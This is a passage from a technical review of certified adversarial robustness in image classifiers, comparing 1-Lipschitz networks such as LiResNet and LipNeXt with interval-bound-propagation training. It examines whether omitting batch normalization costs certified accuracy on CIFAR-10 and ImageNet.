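All five networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, yet their certified accuracy at radius 1 ranges from 0% to 30.8%. One of the 1-Lipschitz networks in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme*, trained for accuracy with a loss based on cosine similarity, classified 91.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 0% even at radius 36/255.

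### From small networks to ImageNet

Li and colleagues used no normalization layers in their 2019 network. They left out BN because it scales the layer's output, so it is not necessarily 1-Lipschitz, let alone gradient norm preserving. They also argued that their network needed BN less, because layers that preserve gradient norms already make training more stable. They dropped residual connections as well, and replaced zero padding with wrap-around padding so that their convolutions could be exactly orthogonal.

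LiResNet brought deterministic certificates to ImageNet in 2023. Certification took less than a minute for all 50,000 validation images. Its blocks do not normalize activations, and Hu and colleagues call it a normalization-free residual network, but it keeps two related features. Each branch has learned channel multipliers, which resemble BN's gains and are part of the linear block. The final layer uses last layer normalization, which rescales each class's weight vector instead of the activations. Neither feature divides by a statistic of the input.

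The adaptive orthogonal convolutions of 2025 extended the construction of Li and colleagues to strides and other features of modern convolutional networks. The 2025 paper's networks use neither BN nor LN, and its main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models also omit last layer normalization. Much of the improvement over 2019 came from using larger networks. Enlarging the earlier kind of network from 2.6 million to 41.3 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 64.3%.

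LipNeXt, published in January 2026, has up to two billion parameters. Each block performs the following steps:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift some channels by one pixel, wrapping around at the edges.
4. Undo the first multiplication, then multiply by a second orthogonal matrix and add a bias.
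5. Take the absolute value of some of the channels.

The block contains no normalization layer, and every step has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The block mixes information between positions with shifts instead of convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that with wrap-around padding, a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

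### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table shows certified accuracy at radius 36/255, or 0.14. A change of this length could alter 1,296 colour values by one brightness level each. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of those in a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Some of the CIFAR-10 networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Generated images | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, certified |
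|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2019 | No | 72.2% | 58.3% | – | – |
| LiResNet, 2023 | No | 81.3% | 66.9% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Adaptive orthogonal convolutions, 2025 | No | 74.0% | 64.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, 2023 | Yes | 82.1% | 70.1% | – | – |
| Adaptive orthogonal convolutions, 2025 | Yes | 85.3% | 75.0% | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | – | – |

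Certified accuracy falls quickly at larger radii. The last LipNeXt model in the table has a certified accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255. On ImageNet, a separate LipNeXt model trained for radius 1 has 22.4% certified accuracy and 41.0% accuracy on unchanged images, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for LiResNet.

LipNeXt does not have the highest certified accuracy at every radius. Trained without generated images, its 256-million-parameter CIFAR-10 model reaches 43.3% at radius 108/255, while Prach and Lampert's largest network, from 2022, reaches 49.0%. The older network is much less accurate on unchanged images, at 71.6%, which fits the trade-off that the offset controls.

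Progress since 2019 reflects larger models, more data and better loss functions, so it does not measure the effect of omitting normalization. On ImageNet, LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, leads BRONet, a 2025 convolutional network with 86 million, by 3.6 percentage points at radius 36/255. When BRONet also trains on generated images, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points.

LipNeXt's certificates also depend on how close its matrices are to orthogonal. Training uses a 16-bit number format and an approximate update that lets the matrices drift slightly, and a correction at the end of each epoch restores orthogonality. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. If the three orthogonal multiplications in each of 32 blocks had a spectral norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the true constant could be 1.10, and the certified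 radii would be 10% too large. A certifier can prevent this by computing a safe upper bound on the spectral norm of each final weight matrix, for example with Gram iteration, and using the product of these bounds in place of 1.

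## What certified networks lose without normalization

Because BN folds into an adjacent affine layer at inference, leaving it out hardly reduces the set of functions that a certified network can compute. Any loss from omitting BN occurs during training. LN cannot be folded this way because its divisor depends on the input, but removing that division from the small review classifiers described earlier lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

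Batch normalization is said to make deep networks trainable, allow large learning rates, raise accuracy and let a network rescale weak features, so certified networks without it supposedly lose these benefits. However, other methods have made very deep certified networks trainable. The best evidence of a real loss is a gap of two to four points in certified accuracy, found with certificates that do not use Lipschitz constants.

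### Trainable depth

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, traced BN's effect on depth to the size of the residual branches at the start of training. Without BN, each branch adds as much variance as its input has, so the variance doubles with every block and reaches 2^ℓ after ℓ blocks. With BN, each branch adds a variance of about 1, whatever the size of its input, so the variance grows only to about ℓ. The BN layer in block ℓ then divides its input by about √ℓ, and the branch contributes 1/(ℓ + 1) of the variance of the block's output, which is 1% in block 99. Most blocks in a deep network therefore start close to the identity, and signals and gradients pass through them almost unchanged.

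If this explanation is right, a single number per block should be able to replace BN. De and Smith removed BN and multiplied each branch by a learned scalar α. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for wide residual networks with d blocks.

| Treatment of the blocks | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No BN, α starts at 1 | 93.0% | Did not train | Did not train |
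| No BN, α starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No BN, α starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No BN, each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | Did not train |

Starting the scalar at a small value made even 1,000-layer networks trainable, with accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points below that of batch normalization. Dividing by √2 keeps the variance constant but was not enough, because the branch and the skip connection then contribute equally.

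These networks had no limit on their Lipschitz constants. A branch weight of 1/√d allows a product bound in the thousands for 100 blocks, as the previous section showed. But De and Smith report that any starting value of 1/√d or smaller works, which includes 1/d. If every branch has Lipschitz constant 1 and the branch weight α stays at 1/d, the product bound remains below 2.72 at any depth.

Su, Byeon and Huang (2021), in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, gave the lack of skip connections, BN and proper initialization as the main reason Lipschitz networks had stayed shallow, with fewer than ten layers. Their experiments support this explanation for skip connections and initialization, but not for BN. They trained 22-layer orthogonal networks on CIFAR-10, all without BN. Accuracy was 69.6% without skip connections, 75.2% with skip connections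 that concatenate channels, and 87.8% with skip connections that take a weighted average, which was about 5 points below an ordinary 32-layer residual network with BN. Initializing the layers to the identity worked best in networks with more than ten layers.

Skip connections and initialization thus mattered a lot, but networks with 22 layers did not need BN. The networks standardize their input images, which raises the Lipschitz bound, so their certificates are not strong. Su and colleagues tested the deep networks with attacks instead.

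In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) took the opposite view of skip connections, arguing that a network which already preserves gradients needs them less and that averaging two branches generally shrinks the gradient. Later models show that both approaches can work. LiResNet relies on skip connections, while LipNeXt kept improving up to 64 blocks without skip connections or BN, so the absence of BN no longer explains why a certified network is shallow.

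### Large learning rates

BN also lets networks train with larger steps, but the benefit depends on batch size. De and Smith trained a 16-layer wide residual network with many combinations of batch size and learning rate, and found that BN made much larger steps useful only with large batches. With small batches, the best learning rates were similar with and without BN, because noise in the gradients limits the useful step size before the shape of the loss does.

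Networks with BN were more accurate even with small batches, so large learning rates cannot be BN's main benefit. The scalar networks could also use larger learning rates as the batch size grew. They closed much of the accuracy gap at small and moderate batch sizes but were still less accurate than networks with BN at large ones.

The 1-Lipschitz constraint itself helps prevent unstable training steps. Béthune and colleagues show that the size of the loss gradient for any weight matrix is at most the size of the gradient at the network's output times the length of the layer's input. Since later layers cannot enlarge the gradient, it cannot explode with depth. Neither paper measured the range of workable learning rates in certified networks with and without BN, so omitting BN may still require some extra tuning or make training with very large batches somewhat slower.

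### Accuracy under a Lipschitz constraint

The largest published accuracy gaps come from *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, whose projection method is described earlier. It reports results for VGG19, a plain network with 19 weight layers, trained with and without BN. The constraint in the table limits the spectral norm of every weight matrix to λ. In networks with BN, it also limits the largest BN factor to λ.

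| VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No BN, no constraint | 88.39% | 56.14% |
| No BN, constraint | 88.98% | 57.51% |
| BN, no constraint | 90.45% | 64.17% |
| BN, constraint | 93.25% | 70.19% |

Under the constraint, BN added 4.3 points in the deep network on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the four tasks. In a much smaller network with two convolutions, it added 0.2 points on handwritten digits and 0.7 on Fashion-MNIST.

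None of these networks had a useful certificate. The paper chose λ for accuracy on held-out images. If λ were 1.5, the product bound for 19 weight layers would be 2,217, and adding a BN layer after each of 16 convolutions would raise it to about 1.5 million. A margin of 5 would then certify a radius of only 0.000002. The paper also estimated spectral norms with a few rounds of power iteration, which can underestimate them.

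The comparison therefore does not measure how much certified accuracy a network loses by omitting BN. It does not hold the Lipschitz bound fixed, because every BN layer adds another factor of up to λ. BN also does not always raise accuracy. In the adversarial training experiments described earlier, ImageNet networks were more accurate without it.

### Rescaling features and the scale of the scores

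Batch normalization (BN) can amplify a feature that varies little, which a 1-Lipschitz network cannot do. This ability seems to matter for training, since networks whose BN layers were rescaled to have Lipschitz constant 1 tended to fail. But as earlier examples showed, amplification alone cannot enlarge a certified radius, because the Lipschitz constant grows with the scores.

Béthune and colleagues argue more generally that a Lipschitz constraint does not limit accuracy. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions and the same robustness to attacks. They also show that for any two-class decision boundary, some 1-Lipschitz function has exactly that boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certificate is exact, because the absolute value of the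 score is the distance an attacker has to move the input.

On this view, 1-Lipschitz networks seemed inaccurate because of their loss function. Suppose two images of different classes are 0.5 apart, and a 1-Lipschitz network with a single output gives them the best possible scores, 0.25 and −0.25. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.58 per image, only slightly below the 0.69 of a network that always outputs zero. Classifying these images correctly therefore reduces the loss so little that training may favor larger margins on other images instead. Multiplying the scores by 20 before computing the loss reduces it to 0.007 per image. The certified radii do not change, because the multiplier is used only in the loss. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature, although it is the inverse of the temperature t that Prach and Lampert divide by.

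With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without BN, skip connections or dropout. Another network, with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a final layer, learned random labels for the CIFAR-100 training images almost perfectly. This shows that a network under the Lipschitz constraint can fit its training data, but not that it will do well on new images.

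The multiplier also determines how much robustness can be proved for the network. The table shows a different, less accurate CIFAR-10 network from the same paper, trained on all the training images.

| Multiplier in the loss | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
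| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

Changing only the multiplier shifted accuracy by 22 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 by 28 points, so comparing networks with and without BN means little if only one of them has a suitable loss.

### Certified training that keeps BN

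Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies a network by computing a lower and an upper limit for every value in it, instead of a Lipschitz constant. Networks trained with IBP usually keep BN. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods of certified training. These methods mostly certify robustness to changes that are limited per colour value. In a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 8 brightness levels allows changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74 but guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.03, so the results are not comparable with those of 1-Lipschitz networks.

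The limits for all values in a layer form a box. If c is the vector of interval midpoints and r the vector of half-widths, an affine layer produces a box with

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function such as ReLU applies directly to both limits. For example, suppose a network computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Their sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU output between 0 and 2, and the result between 0 and 2. The classifier is robust on the whole box if the limits prove that the correct class always has the highest score.

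Boxes can become very loose because they ignore how values depend on one another. If two values each have a half-width of 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives half-widths of 1.41, and rotating them back gives 2, although the two rotations cancel. Orthogonal layers are ideal for a Euclidean certificate, but two of them can double the width of a box. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculate that under a common initialization, a layer with n inputs and the preceding ReLU together widen the intervals by an average factor of √n/4. For a dense layer with 32,768 inputs, this factor is about 45.

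#### What BN does to a box

With fixed statistics, BN multiplies each channel's half-width by that channel's own factor, so a large factor in one channel does not widen the intervals of the others in the same layer. Folding BN into the preceding weights W gives the same intervals, because the matrix D of BN factors is diagonal and so |DW| = |D| · |W|.

The two layers from the section on folding show the consequence. In the layer with independent inputs, an input half-width of 0.1 becomes 0.095 in the channel with the BN factor of 95, because the small weights offset that factor. In the layer with nearly equal inputs, the same half-width becomes 13.5 in the difference channel.

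Shi and colleagues penalize wide intervals early in training. Without BN, the network could reduce this penalty simply by making all its values small. BN prevents this, but it does not tighten the intervals relative to the data, because it divides each channel's interval and the spread of its clean values by the same number. If a channel's standard deviation is below 1, BN even widens the interval in absolute terms.

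#### Choosing the statistics

For the limits to be valid, BN must apply the same mean and variance to every point in the box. Shi and colleagues compute both from the unchanged images in the batch and then apply them to the limits. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training methods, call this the best practice so far, but found two faults in earlier implementations:

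- When training split a batch into parts to save memory, each part used its own statistics, which are less reliable.
- Attacks and the robust part of the loss used running averages, while the part for unchanged images used batch statistics. The two parts of the loss therefore applied to different functions.

Mao and colleagues compute the statistics once from the full batch of unchanged images and use them throughout the training step.

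*SHIELD* (2025) instead computes the mean and variance over the lower and upper bounds together. The mean is then the average midpoint, and the variance is the variance of the midpoints plus the average squared half-width. Wide boxes therefore increase the divisor, which shrinks the boxes. This can make training more stable, but a certificate would cover the deployed network only if that network used the same mean and variance.

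#### BN and inactive ReLUs

BN also changes which ReLUs are active. A ReLU is active if its input interval lies entirely above zero, inactive if it lies entirely below zero, and unstable if it contains zero. An inactive ReLU always outputs zero, so its output interval has no width. IBP training therefore tends to make ReLUs inactive, which tightens the bounds but leaves the network with fewer useful features. BN subtracts the mean, which moves the intervals back towards zero, so more of them lie above zero.

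Shi and colleagues tested batch normalization (BN) in a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, certifying it against pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels. After 160 epochs, certified accuracy was 30.6% without BN and 30.8% with BN after the convolutions only. Adding BN after the hidden dense layer as well raised it to 33.0%. With a 70-epoch schedule, certified accuracy was only 0.3 points higher with full BN than without BN, and it was 0.9 points lower with BN after the convolutions only.

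A further ablation in the paper separates the two steps of BN. These networks also used the authors' new initialization and training penalties.

| Steps of BN in use | Active ReLUs | Inactive ReLUs | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4% | 90.6% | 42.6% | 30.1% |
| Subtracting the mean | 13.5% | 84.7% | 44.6% | 31.9% |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | 16.9% | 80.4% | 45.6% | 32.2% |
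| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 48.3% | 34.4% |

BN raised certified accuracy by 4.3 points, and centering alone accounted for 1.8 of those points. Unstable ReLUs made up only 2 to 3% of all ReLUs in every version, and slightly more with full BN than without it. BN therefore helped by keeping more ReLUs active rather than by making them more stable.

This is the most direct evidence that BN can improve certified accuracy. The network has only seven layers, so the benefit does not require a deep network. However, part of the benefit may be specific to IBP, because most 1-Lipschitz networks use MaxMin or a similar activation function that has no inactive state, so BN could not help them by keeping ReLUs active.

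#### Later results

Mao and colleagues treat BN as a standard part of certified training, placing it after every layer but the last. After they corrected the statistics and tuned all settings, basic IBP certified 56.0% of CIFAR-10 test images against changes of 2 brightness levels, compared with 52.9% in earlier work. They regard the results as proof that setting BN's statistics properly matters, but say they cannot fully separate this effect from that of the tuning.

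Their one partial breakdown suggests that the tuning mattered more. Earlier work had reported 93.10% certified accuracy for IBP on handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The new code reached 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% after tuning. Mao and colleagues did not compare their networks with versions without BN, so the 2021 ablation remains better evidence of BN's value.

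### Is the Lipschitz constraint or the loss to blame?

If Béthune and colleagues are right, the accuracy gap between certified and ordinary networks comes from the loss or from the demand for robustness itself, not from missing normalization. Their argument explains much of the gap. A poorly chosen multiplier can lower a 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy by over 20 points, several times the gain from BN in the IBP experiments.

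But the argument shows only that accurate 1-Lipschitz functions exist, not that training will find them. Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that unconstrained networks have the advantage of BN and skip connections, and they list efficient training of 1-Lipschitz networks as an open research area. A better loss also does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In their table, the multiplier with the highest accuracy gave the lowest certified accuracy at all three radii.

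The scale of the scores also cannot explain every gain from BN. In the IBP networks, the final layer could enlarge the scores with or without BN, yet BN still raised certified accuracy. In the VGG19 networks without a constraint, where the weights could grow freely, BN added 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100. Under the constraint, it added a further 2.2 and 4.7 points. Those extra points may come from the looser bound that the BN layers allowed, which would support Béthune and colleagues. The rest of the gain needs another explanation.

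BN therefore seems to help training in ways that a multiplier in the loss does not. Orthogonal layers and careful initialization may provide the same help, but the experiments above do not test this.

### The missing ablation

To separate the causes, an experiment would have to change normalization while holding the Lipschitz bound fixed:

1. Train one architecture at several depths in three versions: without normalization, with BatchCentering, and with BN. In all three, limit the spectral norm of every affine layer to 1, after merging it with any BN layer.
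2. Tune the loss multiplier, learning rate and initialization separately for each version, with the same computing budget.
3. Fold BN into the final weights, compute a safe upper bound for each merged layer, and report certified accuracy at several radii.
4. Repeat the training without the Lipschitz limit and compare ordinary accuracy.

Comparing the first two versions would show the value of centering, and comparing the last two would show the value of division, both at the same bound. The fourth step would show how much of BN's usual benefit remains under the constraint. BN might well lose most of it, because limiting the merged norm can force a layer to shrink its strongest channels.

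Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although several groups have run parts of it. Shi and colleagues separated centering from division and measured certified accuracy, but they certified with interval bounds rather than a Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a network with BN through its Lipschitz constant, but did not train a matching network without BN. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited the joint norm of convolutions and BN, but measured accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy.

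One obstacle may be that research on IBP and on 1-Lipschitz networks has developed largely separately. Mao and colleagues write that they restrict their benchmark to per-pixel limits because no scalable deterministic training method exists for other norms, but LiResNet had provided deterministic Euclidean certificates on ImageNet the year before.
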